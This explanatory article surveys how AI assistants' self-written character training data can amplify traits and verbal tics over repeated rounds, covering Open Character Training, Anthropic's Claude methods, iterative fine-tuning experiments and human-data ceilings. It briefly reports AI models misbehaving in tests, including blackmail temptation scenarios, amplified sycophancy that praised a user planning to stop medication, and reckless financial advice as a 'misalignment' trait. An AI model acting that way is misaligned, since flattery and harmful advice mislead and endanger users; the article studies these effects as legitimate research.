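# Human-written data and diversity controls for models that write their own character training data

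## How a model's own writing becomes its character training data

In character training, a developer gives an AI assistant the traits, values and manner it has chosen for it. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of documents. It then goes through post-training, a series of shorter steps, including character training, that turn it into an assistant. Character training usually starts from a constitution, a written statement of the character that the training data should express.

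A constitution is short, but training needs thousands of examples. The developers who have described their methods use language models to write many of them, often the model in training or an earlier version of it. Text that either one writes is self-generated data.

Training data written by a model carries the model's habits along with the character that the developer asked for. If the model overuses a phrase, the phrase will be overused in the data too, and a successor trained on those data may use it even more often. A developer can try to limit this by including human-written text, keeping data from earlier rounds of training when adding new data, varying the prompts and personas used to produce the data, and removing repeated phrasing. The developer can also normalise style by rewriting or filtering text to keep its style within a set range.

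### Imitating answers and preferring answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers to prompts. It adjusts the model to make each word of an example more probable, given the prompt and the words before it. This pushes the model toward the frequencies in its training data. If 5% of the examples open with the same phrase, a model that learned them perfectly would open with it 5% of the time, though in practice a trained model may do so more or less often.

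Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works on pairs. Each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. For a single pair the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

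Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how soon the loss levels off as the gap between the two answers widens. The loss depends only on that gap and contains no target frequency for anything. So if a phrase appears in the chosen answers but seldom in the rejected ones, the model can keep lowering its loss by making the phrase more likely, even beyond its frequency in the chosen answers. The formula allows this overshoot in a way that SFT does not, though that doesn't prove it will happen.

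### A pipeline with every step in public

Companies disclose few details of their character training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) published a full pipeline with its code, data and models. The pipeline was applied to three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and eleven personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one.

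In the first stage, the researchers wrote by hand a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous assistant's constitution, for example, describes it as "not afraid to gently tease". The researchers revised the wording after testing early models.

The second stage, DPO, needs prompts that bring out the traits. For each statement, the researchers wrote five prompts by hand and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write 45 more, for a total of about 500 prompts per persona. They added the prompts from LIMA, a small public dataset. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered each prompt with the constitution in its system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation), along with an instruction to embody the traits without disclosing them. The student, the model being trained, answered the same prompts without the constitution. The teacher's answers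 became the chosen ones and the student's became the rejected ones. Before training, the researchers deleted the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning, so the student had to learn to behave as the teacher had, but without the instructions.

Before the third stage, the student's own writing serves only as an example of what to avoid. In the third stage, the student, now in character after DPO, writes 12,000 transcripts, and the researchers train it on them with SFT. Ten thousand are self-reflections, with 1,000 answers to each of ten fixed requests, such as a letter to an old version of itself or a Wikipedia-style biography. The other 2,000 are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. In half of these the copies have complete freedom, and in the other half the researchers invite them to reflect on themselves. The system prompt includes the constitution while the model writes,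 and the researchers again remove the traits before training.

This stage is meant to add detail that ten statements cannot hold. When asked for its biography, the "nonchalant" Llama turned its name into an acronym beginning with "Low-key" and claimed to have eight guiding principles. Training on such text makes these invented details part of the character. Maiya and colleagues intend this, and they report that the extra stage makes the persona harder to dislodge. But no person wrote the new details, and the same process that adds useful nuance can also add irritating mannerisms.

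The researchers noticed that the Llama version of the "flourishing" persona, a candid assistant that tells hard truths, more often softened its answers after the self-written stage, with disclaimers such as "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing". The self-written stage also changed an existing habit. Before any character training, Llama's haiku were repeatedly about winter and moonlight, and this persisted after DPO. Both observations are impressions from manual testing of one small model, not counts, so they don't show whether self-generated data adds more habits than it removes. The researchers also found the prose of the conversations far more varied than that of the self-reflections. They credit this variety with better answers after training and with less severe model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that comes from training models repeatedly on model-written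 text.

### What Anthropic has published about Claude

Anthropic added character training to its Claude models with Claude 3. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) outlines the method. People wrote a list of traits. Claude then generated user messages relevant to a given trait, was shown the traits and wrote several answers to each message, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model, a second model that scores answers, on these rankings and used it to teach Claude the traits. Claude produced all the training data, while people adjusted the traits and closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour.

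Here the model also judges what it writes. If Claude's rankings favour a turn of phrase that Claude also overproduces, the preference model will learn to reward it.

Later accounts disagree about the role of human-written data. Kantrowitz (2025), in *How Anthropic Builds Claude’s Personality*, reported from a press session with Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, that Anthropic asks people to write both the messages and the fitting answers. This conflicts with the 2024 description. Anthropic may have changed its method or added human-written examples to the synthetic ones. But Kantrowitz was paraphrasing, and Anthropic's later statements suggest that it uses synthetic data. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of training data, including conversations, answers and rankings, all of which can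 serve to train future versions. It had asked earlier Claude models for comments on the text. Anthropic uses the 20,000-word constitution in both supervised and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude wrote one dataset, in which users ask for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts the user's prompt, reviews it, writes a first answer, and then rewrites that answer using the relevant section of the constitution. A model trained on the finished set misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, which involved temptations such as blackmail. Without the final rewriting, the rate was 19%. Developers would therefore be reluctant to give up self-generated data, since the model's edits to its own writing produced most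 of the improvement. The tests measured safety, so they cannot show whether the rewriting also spread verbal habits. Anthropic has applied the techniques in this study to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

Human writing enters the two best-described pipelines at these points:

| Ingredient | Open Character Training | Claude, 2024 account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution or trait list | People | People |
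| Prompts for the preference stage | People (five per statement), Llama 3.3 70B (45 per statement), plus LIMA | Claude |
| Preferred answers | GLM 4.5 Air | Claude |
| Less preferred answers | The student | Claude |
| Choice between answers | Fixed rule: teacher beats student | Claude's ranking |
| Requests for self-written transcripts | People | No such stage described |
| Self-written transcripts | The student | No such stage described |

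In Open Character Training, every answer the model learns from is synthetic. LIMA includes its own answers, but the pipeline uses answers from the teacher and the student instead. The human share, the fraction of new training examples that people wrote, is therefore zero for answers.

### The feedback loop

Maiya and colleagues ran their pipeline once per model and persona. The process becomes a loop when a developer uses the finished model to write training data for the next one. In each round, the current model generates data and the next model is trained on them. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) study this loop in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, using a chain of models in which each learns from its predecessor's output.

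Suppose a developer wants a warm assistant. A judge, usually another language model, can score how strongly the answers express this trait on a scale from 0 to 100. That score is the trait level. The current model also has an unintended verbal tic, which is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than the context calls for. This model opens 4 answers in 100 with "Let's sit with that for a moment", including answers about spreadsheets. One round might go as follows (all the numbers are made up).

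1. The developer collects prompts. Wanting warmth, the developer picks mostly messages from people in distress, to which the phrase is at least plausible. Varying prompts and personas acts here.
2. The current model writes answers. Because the prompts lean towards distress, the phrase now opens 6 answers in 100. The developer could also bring in a different model as a writer at this step, which is another way of varying the source.
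3. The developer selects and edits. A judge keeps the warmest half of the answers. The phrase sounds warm, so its frequency among the survivors rises to 9 in 100. Removing repeated phrasing and normalising style both act here.
4. The developer assembles the training set. If half of it is human-written text in which the phrase never occurs, the frequency drops to 4.5 in 100. Keeping human-written data acts here, and so does accumulating, since data from earlier rounds date from before the tic had grown.
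5. The developer trains the next model, which goes back to step 1 as the new writer. None of the five controls touches the training itself, although two other choices do: whether to use SFT or DPO, and whether to continue from the last round's model or start again from the original one (re-initialising).

This loop carries both the trait and the tic from round to round. The developer wants warmth to increase to some level and stay there, since too much is also a fault, as when the assistant consoles somebody who only wanted a tax form. The tic should not become more common at all. Amplification means any increase in either across rounds beyond what the developer intended.

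The data does not mark which traits the developer intended and which it did not, and the constitution only partly helps to tell them apart. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *Open Character Training*, describes Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as an input to the data pipeline, not a statement of the model's final behaviour. In the current constitution, Anthropic says it expects that aspects of Claude's character will not fit the document's vision. The writers of a constitution also would not think to rule out mentions of goblins, a habit that OpenAI's models developed.

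The controls also differ in how well they can remove a verbal tic without reducing warmth. A phrase filter can delete "Let's sit with that for a moment" without affecting the warmth, but human-written answers from people who are not especially warm will reduce both.

In the example, the tic grew before any training, first through the choice of prompts and then through selection. Training may add to that growth. The per-round push, δ, is how far a trained model's trait level exceeds that of its training data. If the data score 60 for warmth and the model trained on them scores 63, δ is 3. Ten such rounds, with each model's answers used unchanged as the next model's training data, would raise warmth from 60 to 90. If δ is zero, step 5 only reproduces the trait level in the data, and any growth must come from the prompts or the judge.

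## Checking whether traits grow at all

Suppose a developer adds human-written data to the loop and warmth stays at 60 for ten rounds. The data may have kept warmth from rising, or it might not have risen anyway. To find out, the developer has to run the loop without any controls. Roe and colleagues did this for seven traits, evaluating more than 1,000 models. In most runs, no trait grew. The clear exception was DPO applied round after round to the same model.

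### How the test worked

The researchers picked traits that are easy to spot. "Bliss" is a mystical, gushing tone, and in one example the assistant tells a lonely user that "the Spiral sees all". "Lucky" is superstitious optimism, and "NVIDIA bear" is pessimism about the chipmaker's shares. The other four are hopelessness, misanthropy, sycophancy (praising and agreeing with users whatever they say) and misalignment. The examples of misalignment were reckless financial advice.

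In the SFT runs, the researchers first trained an original model on a few model-written examples of one trait to make a seed model. The seed model answered everyday questions about work, health and other personal decisions. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and that copy wrote the data for the next round. Each round used only the newest data. Models wrote all the answers, and no judge chose among them.

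GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait. It gave one score from 1 to 100 for the trait and another for coherence. The researchers averaged the numbers GPT-4o-mini might have given, weighted by their probabilities, which makes the scores steadier than using a single number.

They counted a run as amplifying if

max over rounds j ≥ 4 of [ s(round j) − s(seed model) ] ≥ 15

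where s is the trait score. One high round from the fourth onwards is enough. The researchers set the bar at 15 points to stay above the noise in the scores, so the test misses slow growth. A steady push of δ = 3 would cross the line in round 5, but a push of 1 would need 15 rounds, and a shorter run would record it as no change. A seed model that already scores above 85 can't qualify at all.

### Imitation mostly copied the trait or lost it

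Under SFT, traits mostly held their level or faded, and the growth that did occur was fragile. On Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, the trait "lucky" grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples per round. With 26 seed examples, it fell to almost nothing by round 6. There is no obvious reason for two more examples of a trait to reverse its growth, so chance probably played a large part.

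More data made the traits steadier. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per round, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. The average shift in those runs must have been well under one point per round.

Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate how later models learn from web pages containing model-written text. They ran 270 trials with three traits and four models, and the trait grew in 12 of them, or about 4%. In the examples they highlight, which use Qwen3 32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 new documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

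The researchers then repeated SFT runs that had amplified, changing only the random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of sampling and training. In the main comparison, 0 of 10 repeats for "lucky" grew again and 5 of 10 for sycophancy did. They also repeated the runs with a newly trained seed model. Over all the repeats, the counts were:

| Trait | Grew again with the same seed model | Grew again with a retrained seed model |
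| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 repeats in which a trait grew. The other traits grew in 7 of 110 repeats, even though the researchers repeated only settings that had amplified a trait before.

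The figure of 1 in 170 is less reassuring than it looks. The seed model scored about 5 with 14 hopeless examples, about 40 with 16, and over 80 with 18. Because the score was so sensitive to the number of examples, a retrained seed model often failed to pick up the trait, which left nothing to grow. Those repeats mostly show that 16 examples are an unreliable way to instil a trait. They are much weaker evidence about what happens to a trait that a model already has, which is the usual situation in character training.

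### Why continual DPO compounded

The DPO experiment, also on Qwen3 4B, went as follows.

1. The researchers trained the original model on 100 pairs. The chosen answers showed the trait, and the rejected ones came from the original model.
2. The newest model answered between 40 and 160 new prompts, and its answers became the chosen ones. The original model answered the same prompts, and its answers became the rejected ones.
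3. The researchers trained the newest model on these pairs, continuing from its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts).
4. They went back to step 2 with the resulting model.

Here the newest model's answer always counts as the winner, so no judge compares the answers. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who keep preferring the latest version of an assistant.

"Lucky" and bliss increased, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely changed. "Lucky" grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round, across a wide range of settings. The early models scored almost the same as the original, so the growth started from a difference the judge could hardly detect.

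In this setup, training favours anything that the newest model does more often than the original, whether or not the developer wanted it. Suppose the newest model opens with a stock phrase in 8 answers out of 100 and the original does so in 4. The next model then uses the phrase still more, and the gap between chosen and rejected answers widens. Traits still grew when the researchers took the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead of the original.

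The DPO loss restrains how far a model moves from a frozen copy, but in the continual runs the researchers replaced that copy each round with the latest model. The loss therefore restrained movement within each round, while the total distance from the original model could keep growing.

Suppose the phrase starts in 4 of every 100 answers and one round of DPO doubles its odds. With continual training, it appears in about 8, 14, 25, 40 and then 57 of every 100 answers over five rounds. If each round starts from the original model instead, the odds double only once, and the phrase stays at about 8. Real training is less regular because the chosen answers also change from round to round.

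Roe and colleagues similarly found that growth mostly disappeared when they re-initialised. It remained only when they combined a large dataset for each round with a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round.

Traits compound when the weights carry over from the last model and the preference points the same way each time. Carrying the weights over isn't enough by itself. Roe and colleagues saw growth when they did this with DPO, but not with SFT or continual document training. Hopelessness still rose sharply in some SFT runs, but about as often with fresh starts as with carried-over weights.

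Most developers use a judge or a preference model instead of a rule that the newest answer wins. For that case, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition for growth. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from people's preferences. When the training is gentle, the condition comes down to

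change in frequency ≈ k × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the habit − average reward without it)

Here p is the share of the model's answers that show the habit before training, and k is the strength of the training. The habit grows if answers that contain it get a higher average reward than answers that don't. With k = 1 and a reward gap of 0.5, a habit found in 4% of answers gains about 2 percentage points, while one found in 25% gains about 9. Growth speeds up as a rare habit spreads, and slows again once most answers have it. With stronger training, comparing averages isn't enough, because a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether the habit grows or shrinks.

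Shapira and colleagues applied this formula to sycophancy. They found that reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. The formula applies equally to a catchphrase if the judge gives higher scores to answers that contain it.

### Re-initialising as a control

Re-initialising should be added to the five controls because it has the most direct evidence on persona traits. Each round of training starts from the original model, so only the data carry over from the previous round. In DPO, the frozen reference model should also be the original model.

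Re-initialising the model each round doesn't have to erode a character that is wanted. The SFT runs that held bliss steady for 20 rounds re-initialised the model every time, so a few hundred examples per round can be enough to pass on a trait. But bliss is an obvious trait, and a subtler one, such as knowing when to tease, may need more examples or may not carry over at all.

The larger drawback is that whatever the last model learned is lost if it doesn't show up in the new data. Roe and colleagues call the defence "likely unrealistic" because it would stop developers from improving a model cumulatively. They suggest limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another. They also propose alternating DPO with SFT on a fixed, curated dataset, but they haven't tested this.

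### Growth usually damaged the writing

When traits did grow, the writing often degraded. One "lucky" model reached nearly the maximum trait score while answering mostly in clover and sparkle emojis. Hopeless versions of Llama 3.3 70B kept repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural defence, since a model that extreme is also less useful.

The defence is weaker in the cases that matter for character training. In continual DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed high while sentences became very short. One bliss model consoled its user with "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Sycophantic SFT models also stayed fluent, but they began praising users with the template "You're not just X, you're Y", even users who planned to stop taking their medication. This verbal tic spread along with the trait. A developer who wants a warmth score of 60 would also object to 75, and these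 results don't suggest that a rise of that size must make a model incoherent.

Measures of variety can also miss the problem, because a model can become more varied word by word while its character moves steadily in one direction. The researchers tracked the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in an answer. In the continual DPO runs for "lucky", the branching factor rose along with the trait, and it dropped sharply only in the three runs where the model also lost much of its coherence.

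### The prediction from iterated learning

Theory gives some reason to expect traits to grow more than Roe and colleagues found. In iterated learning, each learner learns from the one before. Cognitive scientists use this model to explain how languages change over generations. Ren, Guo and colleagues applied it to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) and proved that, for idealised learners, shared biases grow until one dominates.

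Each learner starts with a prior, P₀(h), which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h about how answers should look before it has seen any. It then reads m examples from its predecessor, settles on the most probable hypothesis and writes examples for its successor. On average, it picks the h that makes this sum largest:

E[ log p(d | h) ] + (1/m) × log P₀(h)

The first term measures how well h explains an example d written by the predecessor, so it favours copying. The second term favours whatever the learner already found likely. This bias acts in the same direction every generation, so even a small one can eventually dominate.

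In a made-up example, a warm assistant opens 6 answers in 10 with a kind word, a plain one opens 4 in 10 that way, and learners have a 65% prior that their teacher is plain. After ten examples, a learner concludes "warm" only if it has seen at least six kind openings. A warm teacher produces that many 63% of the time, while a plain teacher produces a plain successor 83% of the time. If each learner then teaches the next, the chain will usually be plain after enough generations, even if it started warm.

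Ren and colleagues found such drift in experiments. In one, language models repeatedly invented acronyms after reading the previous generation's 20 examples in their prompts. When 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose to about 94% by the end. In another, they repeatedly trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on its own answers, using a second model as a judge to pick the most helpful ones. The answers kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth, but pushing too hard for brevity made the answers less helpful. This experiment supports the theory less clearly, because the growth could come from the judge's preference for longer answers as well as from the trained model's prior.

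These results conflict with those of Roe and colleagues less than they first seem to. The theorem concerns biases the original model already has, but Roe and colleagues added their traits from outside, and the original Qwen3 4B scored only about 2 for hopelessness. A chain that returns to its prior should lose such a trait, as many of the runs with little data did. In the theory, more examples per round also weaken the prior's influence, which fits with bliss staying steady at 250 and 1,000 examples. But the match is loose, and the theory doesn't explain the runs in which hopelessness jumped above 80.

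The proof makes other assumptions that training doesn't meet. It assumes that each learner follows the rules of probability exactly and commits to one hypothesis, but developers usually stop fine-tuning before a model has fully learned its data. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the general trend to hold anyway. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also notes that neural networks are far from being ideal learners of this kind.

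*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) treats the end of the chain as a fixed point, a level that each new round reproduces once the chain has reached it. This avoids the question of whether language models have priors at all, and it is more practical for a developer. If the fixed point for warmth is 40, the same procedure will make a character that starts at 60 cooler and one that starts at 20 warmer.

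In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the models' own text for ten rounds, with 50,000 passages per round, re-initialising from the same base model each time. The language still drifted, with word forms becoming more regular in English, German and Turkish. They report that all five of their predictions came true with large effects, but they had only five runs per condition, so it would be wise to wait for a replication. They also studied grammar, not character. Still, the result makes sense, because a fresh start restores the original model's habits. Llama's tendency to write haiku about winter and moonlight, for example, would return each time.

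### Which pipelines call for controls

Roe and colleagues made their test harsh in some respects by using extreme examples of each trait, replacing all the data every round and including nothing written by people. They explain that milder setups had shown no amplification, which makes the negative result for SFT more convincing.

In other ways the test was easier than real training. The SFT runs had no selection step, so they didn't test the effect of a judge that favours warm-sounding phrases. The prompts were single-turn, but a mannerism may become tiresome only over a long conversation. The datasets were small, the models came from two families, and 12 questions per trait can't cover a whole character. The judge also scored only the trait it was asked about, so a model could start mentioning goblins without losing a point for warmth. Traits can also grow under imitation. A political bias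 grew in GPT-2, a much older model, when other researchers repeatedly trained it on its own text.

A developer should therefore run the actual pipeline without controls for at least five or six rounds, and repeat the whole run several times. Measuring trait levels and phrase counts in the raw answers, the selected answers and the next model's answers helps show where any rise begins. If it appears during selection, the judge is causing it, and if it appears only after training, δ is above zero.

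Some features of a pipeline justify controls even before the test is finished:

- Preference training continues from the last round's model, especially if newer answers usually win. Re-initialising, or a limit on consecutive rounds, is the first thing to try.
- The judge gives higher scores to answers that contain an unwanted habit. The developer can check this before any training by scoring a batch of the current model's answers and comparing the averages with and without the habit.
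- Each round adds only a few dozen examples. Growth and decay are both hard to predict at that size, and adding data is a cheap fix.
- The original model already has the habit. Re-initialising won't remove it, so the developer has to change the data.

The weakest case for controls is SFT from the original model on several hundred unselected answers per round, where traits mostly stayed put.

If a trait does grow, swapping parts of the pipeline can help locate the cause. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes experiments that change the base model, the prompts or the sampled answers while keeping other parts fixed. If the trait still appears with a different set of prompts, the original prompts didn't cause it, and varying them further is unlikely to help.

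## Keeping human-written data in the mix

Re-initialising leaves the original model's habits and the judge's preferences in place, so a developer may also have to change the data, for example by continuing to add human-written examples. If each round adds m human-written examples and k model-written ones, the human share is h = m/(m + k). Both the size of that share and the content of the human-written examples matter.

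### A ceiling on growth

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved that a fixed human share puts a ceiling on drift. They had the internet in mind, where people and models both post text and developers scrape all of it to train the next model. The result covers any average that a developer can measure on a model's outputs, such as the rate of toxic sentences or, in character training, the trait level. Suppose training never moves that average more than δ away from its level in the training data. Then no model in the chain, however long, ends up further from the human level than

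δ × (m + k)/m = δ/h

A simple recursion shows where this comes from. Let e be the number of points by which the current model's trait level exceeds that of the human text. In the next training set, a fraction h of the examples has an excess of zero and the rest has an excess of e, so the average excess is (1 − h) × e. Training then adds its push:

new e = (1 − h) × e + δ

The excess e stops growing when human text removes as much of it each round (h × e) as training adds (δ), which gives e = δ/h.

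This version replaces the data every round. In Taori and Hashimoto's loop the old data stay, and the training set grows to n examples. If b is the excess in the training data, their recursion is at most

new b = (1 − m/n) × b + (k/n) × δ

The chain approaches the same ceiling more slowly because n keeps rising. The data level off at b = kδ/m, and training a model on them adds one more δ, which again gives δ(m + k)/m.

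With a push of 2 points per round, and a first model trained only on human text, the replacing loop produces these excesses:

| Human share | After 5 models | After 10 models | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 20 | none |
| 5% | 9.0 | 16.0 | 40 |
| 25% | 6.1 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |

On this arithmetic, a 5% share is close to useless. It limits growth to 40 points, but that is more than most characters could tolerate, and after five models the trait has grown only one point less than it would have with no human text. A trial of five or six rounds is long enough to detect growth but too short to show whether so small a share contains it. A 25% share works much better. In the earlier example, a push of 3 points took warmth from 60 to 90 in ten rounds. If a quarter of the examples had been human answers scoring 60, warmth could not have passed 72.

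### When the ceiling applies

The proof depends on a property that Taori and Hashimoto call consistent calibration. A training method has it if the average in the trained model's outputs is within δ of the average in the training set, for any training set with the same mix of prompts, including one whose data have already drifted. They also assume that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

The size of the push depends heavily on how the model chooses its words. Suppose 60 of every 100 training answers open with a kind word, and nothing in the prompt indicates which ones will. A model that has learned this perfectly will also open kindly 60 times in 100 if it picks words at random according to their probabilities. If it always gives its most probable opening instead, it will open kindly every time. The push is then 40 points, and even a human share of one half gives a ceiling of 80, which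 rules out almost nothing. Developers who turn down the randomness when generating training data move towards this second case.

The theorem also assumes that the prompts stay fixed from round to round. It therefore doesn't cover a developer who collects more and more messages from people in distress because the warm model handles them well.

The δ/h formula also doesn't cover continual DPO, where Roe and colleagues found the clearest growth, because DPO's loss doesn't tie the trained model's trait level to the level in the chosen answers. Adding human answers to the chosen side may still help, but the formula can't predict by how much, and the model could exaggerate a habit of the human writers just as it exaggerates its own.

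For supervised fine-tuning, a developer can estimate δ by scoring a training set, training a model on it and scoring the model's outputs. Taori and Hashimoto did this with the first model of each chain. They point out that the estimate is a lower bound, because calibration has to hold for every dataset the loop might produce, and the first may be an easy case.

### Toxicity and quotation marks in GPT-2

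Their language experiment is the closest this theory has come to being tested on verbal tics. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and trained GPT-2 small to complete the first half. The first training set had 20,000 human completions. Each later round added 4,000 completions from the latest model and 1,000 from humans, so the human share of new data was 20% and the ceiling was five times δ. They restarted training from the original GPT-2 weights every round.

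The researchers ran the loop with two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, in this case those that together hold 90% of the probability. Beam search looks for the most probable completion as a whole. The researchers tracked the share of completions that a classifier labelled toxic and the number of quotation marks per completion. They chose the second measure after noticing that repetitive outputs contained many quotation marks.

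| After 13 rounds | Nucleus sampling | Beam search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic completions | 14.5%, unchanged | 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Toxicity never rose. The first models were already less toxic than the human completions, 23% of which were toxic, and beam search lowered toxicity further. Quotation marks hardly spread under sampling, but under beam search they more than doubled and exceeded the theorem's upper bound, which Taori and Hashimoto attribute to beam search's lack of calibration. Even when half the data was human-written, beam search amplified quotation marks far more than sampling did.

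Training GPT-2 for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, reduced the problem with beam search. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model became far worse at predicting new text, and a quarter of its five-token sequences came straight from the training set. Sampling is a remedy with fewer drawbacks.

These runs kept all earlier data, so human text made up about 39% of the whole training set by round 13, rather than 20%. The sampling result is therefore evidence for human data and accumulation together.

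Two image experiments in the same paper show how much δ matters. In one, half of the pictures were of dogs and the classifier was well calibrated. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 points with a human share of 20% and by 0.3 points with 50%. In the other, a model described who was doing what in photographs. For activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model answered "woman" about 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with a human share of 20% and 95% with 50%. The first model was already about 20 points too high, and the larger human share lowered the final figure by only 2 points. A developer in that position should reduce δ before paying for more writers.

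Growing the dataset also slowed the growth of bias in the dog classifier, because its calibration improved as data accumulated. When the researchers kept the training set at its original size, the bias grew more and came closer to the predicted upper limit. Character training sets usually don't grow tenfold over a project, so the fixed-size experiment is probably the better guide.

### What the human text holds in place

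The ceiling is measured from the human text, and the human text may be nothing like the character that the developer wants. For a steady push, the chain settles at

final trait level = trait level of the human text + δ/h

This is a fixed point, so the character's starting level makes no difference to where it ends.

In this hypothetical example, the intended warmth is 70 and the push is 2 points. Generic human text, such as forum answers, scores 30. The alternative, text written in character by people who have read the constitution, scores 70.

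| Human share | Settles at, with generic text | Settles at, with in-character text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 70 | 100 (top of the scale) |
| 25% | 38 | 78 |
| 50% | 34 | 74 |

When a quarter of the training data is generic text, amplification stops, but the model loses its character. Its warmth drops from 70 to 62 in the first round and to about 46 after five. When that quarter is in-character text instead, warmth rises by at most 8 points.

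The 70 in the top row is a coincidence, because the upward push and the downward pull happen to cancel there when δ is 2. If δ were 1 or 3, the chain would settle at 50 or 90. When the human share is small, the outcome is very sensitive to δ, which the developer can only estimate.

The formula can also be used to find what the human answers should score to reach a chosen warmth. To finish at 70 with a quarter of human text and a push of 2, they should score 62. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a more elaborate way to steer where the loop settles. The method chooses the reference data and their weight in the mix together, assuming that users' preferences shift along with the outputs. It was tested on small images and on GPT-2 trained on news text, so it should not be expected to hit a specific warmth score such as 70.

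Generic human text is a good anchor against a verbal tic, because ordinary people almost never write "Let's sit with that for a moment". If each round of training adds one such opening per 100 answers, making a quarter of the training data human-written keeps the rate at about 4 per 100. In-character text can do both jobs, provided the writers don't pick up the phrase from the model's examples. If Kantrowitz's account is right and Anthropic asks people to write fitting answers, it is buying this kind of text.

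The illustration assumes that the human and model-written examples answer the same sort of prompt. Often they don't, because the cheapest human text is web pages and the model-written data are chats. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, give some reason to think the difference matters. They ran chains of 20 generations on Twitter posts, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. When they trained on several sites at once, the properties of each site's human text mainly affected what the models wrote for that site.

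If character works the same way, web pages in the mix will have little effect on a chat assistant's warmth or mannerisms. Human-written chat answers would have a much stronger effect, which could reduce the mannerisms but also the warmth. These experiments did not test this on a persona, but it would be easy to check by training once with each kind of human text and scoring the chats.

Kovač and colleagues also report that the models' initial political bias could shrink, grow or reverse, depending on the political lean of the human data. This fits the idea that human data acts as an anchor, pulling the chain of models towards its own lean. Developers therefore need human data that shows the traits they want, since human answers that flatter won't help make a model less flattering.

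Other properties of the human text also correlated with how badly the chains degraded. Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each cluster. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more quality and variety, while well-written clusters tended to lose less of both. Clusters that covered a wider range of meanings also tended to lose less quality. These are correlations, but they suggest using human answers on many subjects in fairly plain words rather than a smaller set of showy ones.

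### When a judge picks the answers

So far the push has been a fixed number of points, but a judge multiplies how common a phrase already is. In the worked example of one round, the choice of prompts and the judge together made a phrase 2.25 times as common, and using human text for half of the training set was not enough to offset that. If that factor applied every round, the phrase would keep spreading until it was too common to multiply further, unless people wrote more than 56% of the examples.

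Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed loops of this kind in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. The current model produces K samples and someone picks one, with better-liked samples more likely to be chosen. The next model learns from a mix of the chosen samples and reference data, which can be human-made or come from the original model.

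Picking one sample out of K can make any type of sample at most K times as common, because at best it wins whenever it appears. The reference data dilute the winners by a factor of 1 − h. Growth stays bounded if the product of the two is below 1:

(1 − h) × K < 1, or h > (K − 1)/K

The human share has to exceed 50% with two candidates per prompt and 75% with four. Above that threshold, a habit can become at most h/(1 − (1 − h)K) times as common as in the reference data, where h is the human share and K is the number of candidates per prompt. With two candidates and a human share of 75%, the limit is 1.5 times.

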